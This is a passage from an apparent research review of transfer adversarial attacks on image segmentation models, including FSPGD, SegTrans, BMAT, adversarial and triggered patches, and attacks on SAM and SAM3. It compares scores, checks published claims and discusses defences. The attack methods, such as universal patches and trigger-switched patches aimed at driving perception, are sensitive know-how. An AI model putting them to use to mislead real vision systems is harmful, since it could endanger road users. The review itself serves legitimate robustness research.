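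Neither loss uses the true label map, so an attacker outside a benchmark doesn't have to guess it. But without labels, the internal loss doesn't identify objects, so it targets the relations between them only crudely. It pairs any two positions with similar features, including neighbouring patches of the same road or sky, and in most street scenes such pairs probably far outnumber those between separate cars.

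### Large gains across backbones

The scores below come from the FSPGD paper's experiments, which used PSPNet-Res50 as the source model, a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. NI is the momentum attack from the same experiments.

| Dataset and target | Clean | PGD | NI | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, PSPNet-Res50 (source) | 80.22 | 7.72 | 7.71 | 3.39 |
| VOC, PSPNet-Res101 | 78.39 | 54.73 | 33.49 | 22.24 |
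| VOC, DeepLabv3-Res101 | 82.88 | 59.41 | 38.52 | 16.84 |
| VOC, FCN-VGG16 | 59.80 | 45.70 | 32.94 | 19.75 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet-Res101 | 65.65 | 18.80 | 15.07 | 5.12 |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabv3-Res101 | 67.16 | 19.35 | 17.07 | 3.29 |

On PSPNet-Res101, FSPGD removes 56 of the 78 points on VOC, compared with 24 for PGD. It also works well against the FCN with a VGG-16 backbone, which has little in common with the source model's backbone. FSPGD uses no momentum, so momentum doesn't explain its lead over NI. The FSPGD paper describes momentum and input transformations as compatible with its losses but leaves them out to keep the comparison clear.

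CosPGD and RP-PGD both do more damage to the source model than this attack does. RP-PGD, a 2025 attack that uses image regions and class prototypes, lowers the source model's score to 0.38. But it transfers less well than PGD to PSPNet-Res101, which still scores 63.80 under RP-PGD, nine points more than under PGD.

The tables list only mIoU, so it's unclear how much of FSPGD's advantage comes from stronger perturbations. If the feature loss gives steadier gradients than cross-entropy, its perturbations will use more of the perturbation budget, as perturbations made with momentum do.

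### The choice of layer

An attack on features needs a layer to attack, and this choice turns out to matter a great deal. With PSPNet-Res50 as the source, attacking block 3_2 leaves PSPNet-Res101 with 22.26, while attacking block 4_2 leaves it with 69.88. The scores for DeepLabv3-Res50 as the source show how the change happens:

| Layer attacked | PSPNet-Res101 | FCN-VGG16 | DeepLabv3-Res101 | DeepLabv3-Res50 (source) |
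|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2_3 | 41.45 | 23.86 | 38.47 | 4.74 |
| 3_1 | 26.37 | 18.81 | 20.33 | 3.47 |
| 3_2 | 21.89 | 19.36 | 16.57 | 3.44 |
| 3_3 | 22.19 | 20.93 | 17.47 | 3.39 |
| 3_4 | 24.19 | 22.22 | 19.22 | 3.35 |
| 3_5 | 24.99 | 23.77 | 19.52 | 3.26 |
| 4_1 | 50.66 | 34.40 | 51.72 | 2.38 |
| 4_2 | 67.71 | 41.08 | 69.74 | 2.36 |
| PGD on the output | 52.96 | 46.39 | 56.35 | 9.74 |

Attacking deeper blocks of the network steadily lowers the source model's score, but transfer peaks at block 3_1 or 3_2 and drops sharply at 4_1. The attack on block 4_2 is the strongest against the source and the weakest against every target model.

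The designers place the best layer in the stage "Conv3_x", at the second block for ResNet-50 and the tenth for ResNet-101. The stage usually called Conv3_x has only four blocks in either network, so they must mean the third of the four residual stages, which has 6 blocks in ResNet-50 and 23 in ResNet-101. Blocks 3_2 and 4_2 are then the 9th and 15th of ResNet-50's 16 blocks if the numbering starts at one, or the 10th and 16th if it starts at zero.

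Attacking features doesn't always help. At block 4_2, FSPGD transfers to the ResNet-101 targets about 14 points worse than PGD, though it still beats PGD against the FCN. This is probably because networks trained for the same task find similar shapes and textures halfway through but process them differently afterwards. The gradient of a loss at block 3_2 passes through only the first nine or ten blocks, so the attack can't exploit quirks of the later ones. This would also fit Gu and colleagues' suspicion that long attacks overfit to ResNet's residual branches, since a shorter path contains fewer of them. Features in the earliest blocks may be too far from the prediction for changes in them to damage it reliably.

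The designers chose the layers that gave the best average transfer in these tests. An attacker who can't see the target couldn't do that, but any block from 3_1 to 3_5 leaves PSPNet-Res101 with 22 to 26 points, so a rough guess would have worked almost as well.

### How much does the context loss add?

If separate objects with similar features really were the obstacle, the internal loss should account for much of the gain. The loss ablation, again from PSPNet-Res50 to PSPNet-Res101 on VOC, shows otherwise:

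| Attack | mIoU of PSPNet-Res101 |
|---|---|
| PGD | 54.73 |
| Internal loss only | 60.96 |
| External loss only | 24.81 |
| Both, with the changing weight | 22.24 |

The external loss alone, which does not compare objects, achieves 92% of the full method's gain over PGD. The internal loss alone is weaker than PGD. Most of FSPGD's gain therefore comes from pushing middle-layer features away from their clean values, as TAP already did in attacks on classifiers.

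*FSPGD* acknowledges that the internal loss is weak on its own and that a fixed equal mix of the two losses does no better than the external loss alone. It argues that the order matters because making similar regions differ in the early steps helps the later steps push them away from their clean features. The ablation is consistent with this, although the benefit is only 2.6 points.

Those points may have a simpler explanation. Cosine similarity reaches its maximum when two vectors are identical, and a smooth function is flat at its maximum, so the external loss has no gradient on the clean image. FSPGD starts from random noise, which moves the features slightly off the maximum, but the gradient there mostly pushes them further in the direction the noise moved them. The internal loss doesn't have this problem, because two different positions rarely have identical features. It may help only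 by giving the first few steps a useful direction. That would also explain why a fixed mix gains nothing, since it keeps optimizing the internal loss long after those steps. Replacing the internal loss with a few initial steps of ordinary cross-entropy would test this.

The threshold test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Transfer was best at a threshold of $\cos(\pi/3)$. The FSPGD paper attributes the weaker transfer at lower thresholds to unrelated pairs, and at higher thresholds to too few pairs. FSPGD beat the output-based attacks at every threshold tested, as one would expect if the external loss accounts for most of its advantage.

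### How SegTrans hides the context

SegTrans divides the image into 16 equal cells, keeps one randomly placed patch in each (a 32 × 32 square by default), and blacks out the rest. On a 512 × 512 image, this keeps about 6% of the pixels. The source model might receive a wheel in one corner and some sky in another, but never enough of the scene to relate one object to the next.

Each step uses $T = 5$ masks $m_1, \dots, m_T$ and raises the sum of the losses:

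$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} L\big(f((x + \delta) \odot m_j),\, Y\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so a mask value of 0 blacks out a pixel and blocks its gradient. Each mask therefore changes the perturbation only in the patches it leaves visible. The masks vary from step to step, so most of the image contributes over the default ten steps. The patches stay in their original places, so the label map still lines up with the image, and SegTrans avoids the misalignment that weakened other transformation attacks.

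The several masks are also meant to counter what Song and colleagues call "feature fixation". They argue that ordinary attacks rely on the particular regions to which the source model pays attention, and they support this with heat maps in which four networks respond to different parts of the same image. Summing over random patches is supposed to imitate those differences. This is a remedy for the overfitting described in earlier sections, and it could work even if context played no role.

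### What SegTrans achieves

Song and colleagues tested SegTrans on four network designs (FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabv1 and DeepLabv3+), each with three backbones (MobileNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). They used all twelve networks as both source and target on two datasets, which gives 288 results. Their "attack success rate" is the number of mIoU points the target loses. The caption of the full matrix describes the entries as remaining mIoU, but they match the losses in the paper's other comparison.

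Subtracting the losses from the clean scores and averaging by backbone gives the mIoU that remains:

| Target | VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 65.1 | 59.7 |
| The source model itself | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Same backbone, other design | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| Other backbone | 21.1 | 12.3 |

These results follow the same pattern as Jia and colleagues' matrix for PGD, but cover a wider range of designs. An FCN on ResNet-50 has no pyramid pooling, yet perturbations made on it lower the score of a PSPNet with the same backbone by 69.9 of its 71.5 points. SegTrans is meant to defeat context, so its success against PSPNet may not show that context doesn't hinder transfer. But how much of the damage still fails to transfer depends on the backbone, and hardly at all on how the rest of the network gathers context.

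Song and colleagues claim "an ASR of over 50% across 288 different experimental settings". This is true of the average, which is 50.3, but not of every setting. The average includes 24 white-box entries, in which source and target are the same network, and without them it falls to 49.4. Of the 288 entries in their matrix, 128 are below 50. The lowest is 24.95, for an attack from DeepLabv3+ on MobileNet to DeepLabv3+ on ResNet-101, which leaves the target with 50.7 of its 75.6 points on VOC.

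They also write that the choice of source model has little impact. But on VOC, attacks made on the FCN with ResNet-101 lower the twelve targets' scores by 56.5 points on average, while those made on DeepLabv3+ with MobileNet lower them by 36.4.

SegTrans outperforms the other attacks it is compared with in all twelve settings. It removes 51.6 points on average, compared with 43.0 for EBAD (the method based on several source models), 41.8 for momentum and 29.8 for PGD. The margin over the next-best attack varies widely. When attacks are transferred from DeepLabv1 to DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes, SegTrans removes 54.10 points and a method listed as A-FGSM removes 53.72.

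### A more visible perturbation

SegTrans's perturbations are also the strongest in the comparison. Song and colleagues measure this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which is lower for stronger perturbations:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{r}$$

where $r$ is the root-mean-square change on the 256-level scale. All the attacks have a limit of 8 levels, and an attack that changed every value by the full 8 would have a PSNR of 30.1.

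| Attack | PSNR on VOC | Typical change $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.6 | 3.3 levels |
| EBAD | 37.7 | 3.3 levels |
| Momentum | 32.2 | 6.3 levels |
| SegTrans | 30.5 | 7.6 levels |

SegTrans uses nearly the whole budget, and its perturbations are more than twice as large as those of PGD and EBAD. Its PSNR is nearly 6 decibels below the other methods' average of 36.43, which means that its perturbations are about twice as large as is typical for those methods. Song and colleagues call the PSNR "slightly lower", which understates the difference, and consider the result a good balance between damage and stealth. The perturbations stay within the 8/255 limit, so the comparison is within the rules, but the scores alone can't show whether SegTrans finds better directions for its perturbations or only makes them larger.

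They also ran SegTrans at smaller budgets on VOC, from ResNet-50 sources to DeepLabv3+ on ResNet-101, which helps to answer this. At 4/255, no colour value can change by more than 4 levels, so the perturbation is at most a fifth stronger than PGD's at 8/255. SegTrans still removed over 48 points on average at 4/255, and 60.7 at 8/255. PGD at 8/255 removed 37.7 from the same target with the same three source designs. Close to half of SegTrans's lead over PGD therefore remains when the perturbations are about equally strong, and the rest probably comes from using more of the budget.

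In Song and colleagues' timings, SegTrans is 18% slower than PGD on VOC (1.93 images per second against 2.36) and 23% slower on Cityscapes (2.19 against 2.86). The claim that it adds no computational overhead therefore needs some correction too, as does their statement that it runs within 6% of PGD's speed. Five masks per step should require about five times as many passes through the network, so the measured slowdown is surprisingly small unless the five run together as a batch.

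### With and without background

In their most direct test of the context explanation, Song and colleagues removed the background around the objects and attacked what remained. The attack was more successful on these images at every stage, on both datasets, which they take as confirmation of tight coupling. They show the result as curves over the attack's iterations, without a table of scores.

A network that relies on context would behave this way, but there are other possible explanations. An object cut out and placed on black looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be less sure of its labels even before the attack. Comparing clean scores with and without the background would help to rule this out. Removing the background also leaves fewer regions for a single perturbation to attack.

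Even a clean result would show how strong the attack is, not how well it transfers. The background could explain the transfer gap only if removing it helped the attack more on the target model than on the source model, and the test doesn't compare the two.

In another control, the researchers replaced the masked images with entirely black ones. The attack then removed only 2.76 points, about as much as random noise (2.53). This shows that the visible patches matter, which was expected because an attack needs some image content. A more informative control would keep the same number of pixels in a single square. Sixteen 32 × 32 squares have the same area as one 128 × 128 square, which could contain a rider together with the bicycle. If a randomly placed large square worked as well as the scattered small ones, the benefit would come from random masking rather than broken context.

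The patch-size tests come close to this. Transfer was best at a side length of 32 and declined for larger squares, a decline Song and colleagues attribute to redundant information. Larger squares keep more context, but they also make successive masks more alike, so a lack of variety could cause the same decline. Running SegTrans on classifiers would also help, since tight coupling should matter less there, but Song and colleagues say they have not yet done this.

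### Later evidence and other routes to the same scores

In Liang and Pun's experiments from March 2026, the two attacks that shuffle blocks, BSR and I-C, were the weakest of the four on Cityscapes, even with moved labels. If hiding context helped in general, scrambling the picture this way should transfer particularly well. The result counts more against that broad claim than against SegTrans itself, because shuffling surrounds each block with misleading context, while masking leaves it with none.

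EroSeg also attacks context. It flips uncertain pixels first, which is meant to cause errors in the pixels around them. Song and colleagues tested it in January 2026 on PSPNet and DeepLabv3, both with ResNet-50 backbones, so the tests can't show whether damage to context transfers to a different backbone.

*A Generative Victim Model for Segmentation* (May 2026) uses a different way to attack without the source model's labels. It estimates the gradient of the data distribution and moves the image towards regions where natural images are rare, similar to what Zhu and colleagues did for classifiers. This requires no assumption about how a network relates one object to another. Its abstract reports effective and transferable attacks on segmentation models.

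*FSPGD* concludes that good transfer "cannot be achieved by perturbing output logits alone". Other results contradict this. From PSPNet-Res50 to PSPNet-Res101 on VOC, the three attacks designed to fix scale, features and context end up at similar scores, all with a budget of about 8/255:

| Attack | Where it computes the loss | Clean score of PSPNet-Res101 | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
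| Dynamic scaling | output | 79.11 | 16.10 |
| SegTrans | output | 77.97 | 17.13 |
| FSPGD | block 3_2 | 78.39 | 22.24 |

The table can't be used to rank the attacks, because each group trained its own networks and dynamic scaling ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 10 for SegTrans and 20 for FSPGD. PGD was much weaker on FSPGD's networks, where it left 55 points, than on those of Gu and colleagues, where it left 37, so FSPGD may have had the harder task. But dynamic scaling and SegTrans both compute an ordinary cross-entropy on the output, and dynamic scaling leaves the context intact. All three keep the attack from fitting the complete source model on one fixed view of the image. Dynamic scaling and SegTrans do this by changing the view, and FSPGD does it by leaving out the later layers.

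## Do attacks reach transformers, promptable models and hardened networks?

If whether an attack transfers depends largely on the backbone, perturbations made on convolutional networks should do much less damage to a transformer. Transformers cut the image into small tiles and use attention to combine information from distant tiles, even in their early layers, whereas a convolutional filter combines information only from its immediate neighbourhood.

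### From convolutional networks to transformers

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, from August 2026, tests this on ten Cityscapes networks, eight convolutional and two transformers (SegFormer and SETR). It introduces an attack called BMAT. The table shows mIoU for three source models. Each convolutional score is an average over all the convolutional networks except the source.

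| Source model | Attack | Convolutional networks | SegFormer | SETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 77.6 | 76.54 | 78.10 |
| FCN | PGD | 4.6 | 33.96 | 42.09 |
| | Momentum | 4.2 | 27.81 | 38.75 |
| | BMAT | 3.3 | 26.58 | 38.35 |
| DeepLabv3-Res50 | PGD | 7.1 | 41.04 | 48.37 |
| | Momentum | 5.2 | 32.99 | 43.38 |
| | BMAT | 2.7 | 28.53 | 42.61 |
| SegFormer | PGD | 32.1 | 1.85 (source) | 43.16 |
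| | Momentum | 23.3 | 2.09 (source) | 38.95 |
| | BMAT | 11.8 | 2.70 (source) | 37.52 |

PGD perturbations computed on the FCN leave every other convolutional network with less than 9 points, but SegFormer keeps 44% of its clean score and SETR keeps 54%. Transformers aren't inherently robust, since PGD computed on SegFormer itself reduces its score to 1.85. Attacks also transfer poorly in the other direction, as the SegFormer perturbations leave the convolutional networks with 32 points on average.

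SETR scores about the same whether the perturbation comes from SegFormer, which is also a transformer, or from the FCN, so an attack doesn't transfer better just because both models are transformers. The two transformers have quite different backbones, with SegFormer's producing feature grids at several resolutions and SETR's keeping a single resolution throughout.

The very low scores of the convolutional models are not comparable with those of the VGG-based FCNs in earlier experiments, because the paper's main text gives neither the perturbation budget nor the backbone of the FCN used to generate the attacks. The scores suggest a ResNet-50, since under PGD from the FCN, PSPNet and DeepLabv3 keep about 3.5 points with that backbone and about 7 or 8 with a ResNet-101.

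Pixel weighting does not help here either. With attacks crafted on the FCN, SegFormer scores 35.30 under CosPGD and 36.65 under SegPGD, both slightly higher than under plain PGD, which means the attacks are slightly weaker. Adding momentum lowers the transformers' scores by 3 to 8 points. It also lowers PSPNet-Res50's score from 32.47 to 24.60 when the attack is crafted on SegFormer, whereas *FSPGD* reports no gain from momentum between the same two architectures.

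### Adapting the source model during the attack

An ordinary transfer attack keeps the source model fixed. BMAT changes the source model's weights $\omega$ while it computes the perturbation $\delta$. With $f_\omega$ for the source model, the inner problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \max_{\omega} \; \big[ -L(f_\omega(x+\delta), Y) - \tau\, L(f_\omega(x), Y) \big]$$

The minimum over $\delta$ raises the loss on the attacked image, as in PGD. The maximum over $\omega$ lowers the loss on both the attacked and the clean image, so the network learns to resist the perturbation while still labelling the clean image correctly. The coefficient $\tau$ sets how much the clean image counts. One backward pass supplies both gradients, and the attack restores the original weights for each new batch of images.

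This is a brief form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The BMAT paper justifies it with the idea that perturbations made on robust networks exploit features that more models share. A perturbation that relies on a quirk of the source model stops working once the weights change, so the attack has to exploit other features.

BMAT also learns which perturbation to start from. A second network, GCNet, evaluates the perturbation that the inner loop produces. BMAT then estimates how to change the starting perturbation to raise GCNet's loss, updates it accordingly and repeats the inner loop. Differentiating through every inner step would take too much memory, so BMAT approximates the gradient by solving a linear system with conjugate gradients. Most of the improvement comes within the first three rounds. Finally, an ordinary attack on the original source model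 starts from the learned perturbation.

The segmentation version of BMAT includes momentum, so the fair comparison is with the momentum attack rather than PGD. BMAT gains little over the momentum attack when attacks transfer from convolutional networks to SETR (0.4 and 0.8 points) and somewhat more when they transfer to SegFormer (1.2 and 4.5 points). It gains much more when they transfer from SegFormer to the convolutional networks, halving those networks' average score.

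The ablation separates the learned start from the changing weights, using the two convolutional sources. The learned start alone makes transfer to SETR slightly worse than momentum does, and the changing weights more than make up for this. Together, the two parts give these results:

| Source and method | DeepLabv3-Res101 | SegFormer | SETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, momentum | 6.52 | 27.81 | 38.75 |
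| FCN, with learned start | 4.64 | 27.16 | 40.07 |
| FCN, with both | 5.30 | 26.58 | 38.35 |
| DeepLabv3-Res50, momentum | 9.55 | 32.99 | 43.38 |
| DeepLabv3-Res50, with learned start | 3.96 | 29.78 | 44.42 |
| DeepLabv3-Res50, with both | 4.54 | 28.53 | 42.61 |

Changing the weights improves transfer to the transformers by 0.6 to 1.8 points and slightly weakens transfer to DeepLabv3-Res101. This fits the claim that adapting the source model helps attacks transfer across families, but the effect is small.

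BMAT gains most when SegFormer is the source, but the ablation doesn't include that case. GCNet may explain much of the gain, because it is a convolutional network and so gives the attack feedback from the same family as the targets. Another test also suggests that the extra network helps mainly against networks like itself. With DeepLabv3-Res50 as the source, replacing GCNet with SegFormer lowered SegFormer's own score from 28.53 to 12.32, but SETR's only from 42.61 to 41.86.

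BMAT can get feedback from a version of the source model with randomly varied weights instead of an independent second network. In a classification test, this version of BMAT raised the success rate on MobileNet from 36.58% with PGD to 63.16%, but on ViT, a plain vision transformer, only from 4.22% to 4.28%.

Simpler attacks can also transfer from SegFormer to other networks. In Liang and Pun's experiments, transforming the image and moving its labels to match lowered the average score of eight other networks to about 11 points, without feedback from a second network. Their budget was 10/255 and their targets were different, so this doesn't show which attack is stronger, but it makes BMAT's more complicated optimisation look less essential.

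### One patch for every image

To add a faint perturbation to a whole image, an attacker has to change the image file or the camera's output. An adversarial patch is a small, visible pattern that an attacker could in principle print and attach to an object. With a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

$$x^{adv} = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot q$$

where $q$ is the pattern. Inside the patch, colours can take any value, so the limit is on area rather than on the change to each pixel. To cause errors elsewhere in the label map, the patch has to act through the network's use of surrounding pixels.

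In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a universal patch, one pattern applied to every image. It measures 200 × 200 pixels, or 1.9% of a Cityscapes image. Their source models were SegFormer, a transformer, and PIDNet-S, a small real-time convolutional network.

Training begins on SegFormer alone, with extra weight on the pixels it labels correctly. Halfway through, PIDNet-S is added, and the attack then favours pixels whose predictions have moved furthest from the clean prediction, an idea taken from TranSegPGD. Aggarwal and colleagues replaced KL divergence with the bounded Jensen-Shannon divergence and report that this lowered mIoU by a further 1.84% on average, which supports the concern that a few extreme KL values can distort pixel selection.

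The gradients from two source models can also conflict. If SegFormer's gradient would raise a colour value and PIDNet-S's would lower it by the same amount, their average leaves the value unchanged. The training loss therefore rewards patches for which the two gradients have a high cosine similarity. It also includes terms that draw SegFormer's attention to the patch and break up object boundaries. Randomly scaling, rotating and moving the patch during training makes it less dependent on one exact view.

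The patch goes near poles because SegFormer was least certain about that class on clean images. In the results below, the "single-source patch" is an earlier patch that another group trained on PIDNet-S.

| Network | Role | Clean | Random patch | Single-source patch | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S | source | 86.95 | 86.51 | 77.91 | 72.99 |
| SegFormer | source | 74.34 | 74.31 | – | 67.77 |
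| PIDNet-M | target | 86.81 | 86.18 | 86.15 | 73.93 |
| PIDNet-L | target | 90.35 | 89.96 | 89.84 | 75.30 |
| BiSeNetV1 | target | 71.49 | 70.57 | 71.20 | 64.10 |
| BiSeNetV2 | target | 69.08 | 68.45 | 68.48 | 60.36 |

A random patch lowers scores by at most a point, so covering part of the scene doesn't explain the larger drops. The single-source patch lowers PIDNet-S by nine points but affects PIDNet-M no more than a random patch does, even though both are versions of the same network. OmniPatch lowers both by 13 or 14 points. It differs from the single-source patch in its sources, losses and placement, so we can't tell from the table alone which change made transfer possible.

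OmniPatch, an adversarial patch trained on both transformer and convolutional models, can transfer to new convolutional networks. Aggarwal and colleagues present it as working across both families, but the only transformer in their experiments was used for training, so the results don't show whether the patch transfers to a new one.

The targets also keep at least 83% of their clean mIoU, far more than most of them would under a strong whole-image attack. The patch could still be dangerous if it erased a nearby pedestrian from the label map a car relies on, even though that error might barely change the average over all classes and images. Aggarwal and colleagues tested only digital images, and they acknowledge that the pattern is conspicuous and still needs physical tests.

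### Patches with a trigger

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a patch whose effect changes when something else in the scene changes. A patched traffic sign might keep its correct label until someone places a traffic cone nearby. The attacker optimises two losses together, one for the scene without the cone and one for the scene with it. In segmentation, pixels in the target region have a weight of 0.9 and the rest 0.2.

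Success is also measured locally. An attack has to produce the chosen label both with and without the trigger, and the overlap score within the target region has to change by at least 0.5. On Cityscapes, the attack succeeded in 88.7% to 93.0% of cases on DeepLabv3, SegFormer and SETR. A distant object can therefore control the labels on all three networks, but these rates don't measure transfer between them.

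A few of the rates are inconsistent. Against SETR, a patch that switches between two wrong labels has a success rate of 88.4% with the trigger present and 89.4% for both conditions together. The joint rate can't be higher if both figures use the same images. The error is too small to change the broader finding.

Object detectors were harder to control than segmentation networks in the version with two wrong labels, where joint success ranged from 41.6% to 54.9%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to segmentation networks' greater use of surrounding pixels. This is some evidence that context can help an attacker as well as protect an object, though the two tasks also define success differently.

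In tests on depth estimation, where a network predicts how far away each object is, attacks showed only limited transfer, particularly between convolutional networks and transformers. Whole-image attacks on segmentation models show the same pattern.

SwitchPatch comes closer to a real driving system than the other attacks here because its designers printed patches and filmed them on roads. In one test, a cone near a stop sign triggered an attack on the detector YOLOv5. As they moved the cone away from the sign, the attack's success rate with the cone present fell from 95.5% to 51.5%. The physical tests cover object detection, sign classification and depth estimation, but the segmentation results come from digital images, so they don't show that a printed patch would mislead a vehicle's segmentation network.

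### Masks without class labels

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever region a user indicates with a point or a box. Its masks have no class labels, so mIoU over classes does not apply. To evaluate an attack, researchers can compare SAM's mask with the true outline or with its mask for the clean image. They can also measure how well another system performs with SAM's features.

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach. SAM has a large transformer that encodes the image, a small network that encodes the prompt and another that draws the mask. The paper's attack, VeSCA, uses only the image encoder and pushes the attacked image's features away from those of the clean image. It needs no prompt or label map.

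Instead of looking for one perturbed image, VeSCA looks for a region in which every image is harmful. It computes four perturbed versions of the picture, which form the corners of a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron. A random weighted average of the corners gives a new image inside the simplex:

$$x^{adv} = \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m x_m, \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m = 1$$

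The attack raises the loss on such averages and rewards a larger simplex volume, so that the corners don't collapse to one point. It builds four simplexes and takes its final image from them. A perturbation in the middle of a large harmful region should depend less on the encoder's exact weights.

The starting corner also matters. VeSCA pulls the image's features towards the average features of 40 images from SAM's training data. This may erase what is distinctive about the original image, because the average over 40 unrelated pictures doesn't resemble any particular scene. That would make it consistent with Zhu and colleagues' success with moving images away from the data distribution, even though VeSCA uses training data as its target.

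Qin and colleagues tested the perturbations on systems built on SAM's encoder, some of which use an adapted or retrained version. The perturbation limit was 10, presumably on the 256-level colour scale. In the table, "Whole SAM" is an attack that uses the complete model instead of the encoder alone.

| System | Measure | Clean | Whole SAM | Momentum on encoder | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow detection | Balanced error, % | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 13.2 |
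| Road mapping | Recall, % | 67.9 | 47.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| Grounded SAM | Average precision, % | 51.3 | 46.4 | 42.1 | 28.9 |

Balanced error is the average of the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so a model that called every pixel a shadow would score 50%. The shadow detector therefore still labels most pixels correctly, although its error rate is 13 times as high as without the attack. The attack does more damage to the road mapper, which finds only a fifth of the road network in aerial images, down from about two-thirds. Grounded SAM, which accepts text, keeps over half its score, perhaps because a separate detector first locates the objects.

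Attacks on the whole of SAM transfer worst to all three systems. Qin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. FSPGD similarly transferred better when it left out the later layers. The three systems share an encoder with the source model, so these results are another case of strong transfer within a backbone. They don't show that the perturbations would work on a segmentation network with an unrelated encoder.

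### From SAM3 to SAM3.1

SAM3 also accepts a noun phrase, such as "yellow taxi", and outlines every matching object. It gives each candidate mask $i$ a score

$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(r)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, $\ell_i$ measures how well the candidate matches and $r$ measures whether the concept is present at all. SAM3 keeps masks with a score above 0.5. If a taxi has a match probability of 0.9 and the presence probability is also 0.9, its score is 0.81. Lowering the presence probability to 0.5 gives 0.45, and the taxi disappears even though its outline hasn't changed.

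In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) used only 100 training images to compute one faint perturbation (budget 8/255) for all images and phrases. The attack lowers SAM3's final scores, shrinks and displaces its masks, and pushes its image features away from their values on clean images.

They then added the perturbation to SAM3.1's input images, without using that model's gradients. Average precision, which rewards a model for finding each object with an accurate mask, fell from 45.75 to 13.66 over five datasets. On SAM3, the source model, it fell from 59.43 to 18.73. SAM3.1 kept 30% of its clean score and SAM3 kept 32%, so the attack hurt both models about as much, relative to their clean scores. A second measure, which also checks whether the model correctly decides that a concept is present, fell from 51.72 to 20.24 on SAM3.1.

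SAM3.1 keeps SAM3's text interface and way of scoring candidates. Wang, Zhang and Yang see the result as evidence of weaknesses shared across the SAM3 family. They didn't measure how similar the two encoders are. Closely related weights could explain the result, as they might explain transfer between networks with the same ResNet.

Their ablation also shows that the presence score is a harder target than the taxi example suggests. Attacking it instead of the combined score left SAM3 with 57.34 points, almost its clean score, while attacking only the match scores left it with 37.45. Removing the feature term weakened the attack more than removing any other term.

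Perturbation strength mattered even more. SAM3 kept 56.73 of its 59.43 points at 4/255, but only 18.73 at 8/255 and 5.81 at 16/255. Testing only at 4/255 would have made the model look nearly immune to a universal perturbation.

The perturbation also affects video, where SAM3 carries information forward from earlier frames. Attacking only the first of 15 frames lowered average precision on the later, clean frames by 4 points. Attacking the first 14 lowered average precision on the last frame by 10.36 points. This could matter for a camera that processes a continuous scene, but the researchers perturbed video files and didn't test a physical camera.

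### Networks trained to resist attacks

Song and colleagues describe two common defences for segmentation networks besides adversarial training. Pruning removes weights or neurons that the network can do without, in the hope of also removing fragile connections. Corruption adds noise to the input image or changes it in other ways to disrupt the perturbation.

Blurring and resizing images weakened attacks on segmentation models in Arnab and colleagues' experiments, but dynamic scaling makes perturbations much less sensitive to resizing. A defence that works against one attack can therefore fail once the attacker plans for it.

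The BMAT experiments on classifiers include a particularly clear test of adversarial training. Inception-ResNet-v2 appears both in its ordinary form and in a hardened one, trained partly on images carrying perturbations from other networks. With ResNet-50 as the source, the percentages of images fooled are:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.64 | 5.58 |
| Momentum | 22.02 | 8.82 |
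| BMAT with momentum | 34.78 | 14.72 |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 20.34 | 17.60 |

Hardening cuts the success of the first three attacks by about 60%. But the attack in the last row, which fine-tunes the source model first, fools the hardened network nearly as often as the ordinary one. It also fools two hardened versions of Inception-v3 on about 25% of images, compared with about 10% for PGD. The source model's training can therefore matter as much as how the attack updates the perturbation.

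A hardened source can be effective in segmentation too. In the 2022 SegPGD experiments, perturbations made on a hardened PSPNet did almost as much damage to a hardened DeepLabv3 with the same backbone. A hardened segmentation network that withstands perturbations from an ordinary source may therefore still be vulnerable to those from a source with similar training.

Wang, Zhang and Yang tried to defend SAM3 with less retraining by keeping the image encoder fixed and retraining only the later part that finds and scores objects. Under the original perturbation, average precision rose only from 18.73 to 20.84. The small gain is unsurprising, because the attack depends heavily on changing the encoder's features and the defence does not retrain the encoder.

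The retrained model scored higher, at 32.28, under a new perturbation computed for it. That isn't evidence of robustness, because an attacker could keep using the old perturbation. Another defence combined the answers to several wordings of the same phrase, but it lowered the score on clean images to 16.55, below the undefended model's score under attack.

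## How should published transfer results be read and compared?

Jia and colleagues report that PSPNet-Res101 scores 36.91 points on PASCAL VOC under a plain PGD attack from PSPNet-Res50, while *FSPGD* reports 54.73 for the same attack and models. The clean scores are nearly the same (79.11 and 78.39), and the budget, step size and number of steps are also nearly the same. Few new attacks improve on the ones they replace by as much as this 18-point gap. A difference between two attacks' scores taken from separate papers may therefore come from how each laboratory ran its experiments rather than from the attacks.

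### The usual protocol

Most groups attack the validation images of VOC and Cityscapes, because both the attack loss and mIoU require true label maps. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, lists VOC's 1,456 test images as unlabelled. Cityscapes has 2,975 training, 500 validation and 1,525 test images.

Papers report different sizes for VOC's validation set. Jia and colleagues and *FSPGD* give 1,499 images, while Song and colleagues give 1,449, which is correct. Dataset Ninja lists 1,464 training and 1,449 validation images, matching its combined total of 2,913, and Deci's *SEG* (2023), an automated summary of the data, has the same counts. The 1,499 figure is probably a typing error and is unlikely to have changed any score.

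Attack settings vary more. These are the ones that four groups used for their own attacks:

| Study | Budget | Step size | Steps | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1,000 | clean image |
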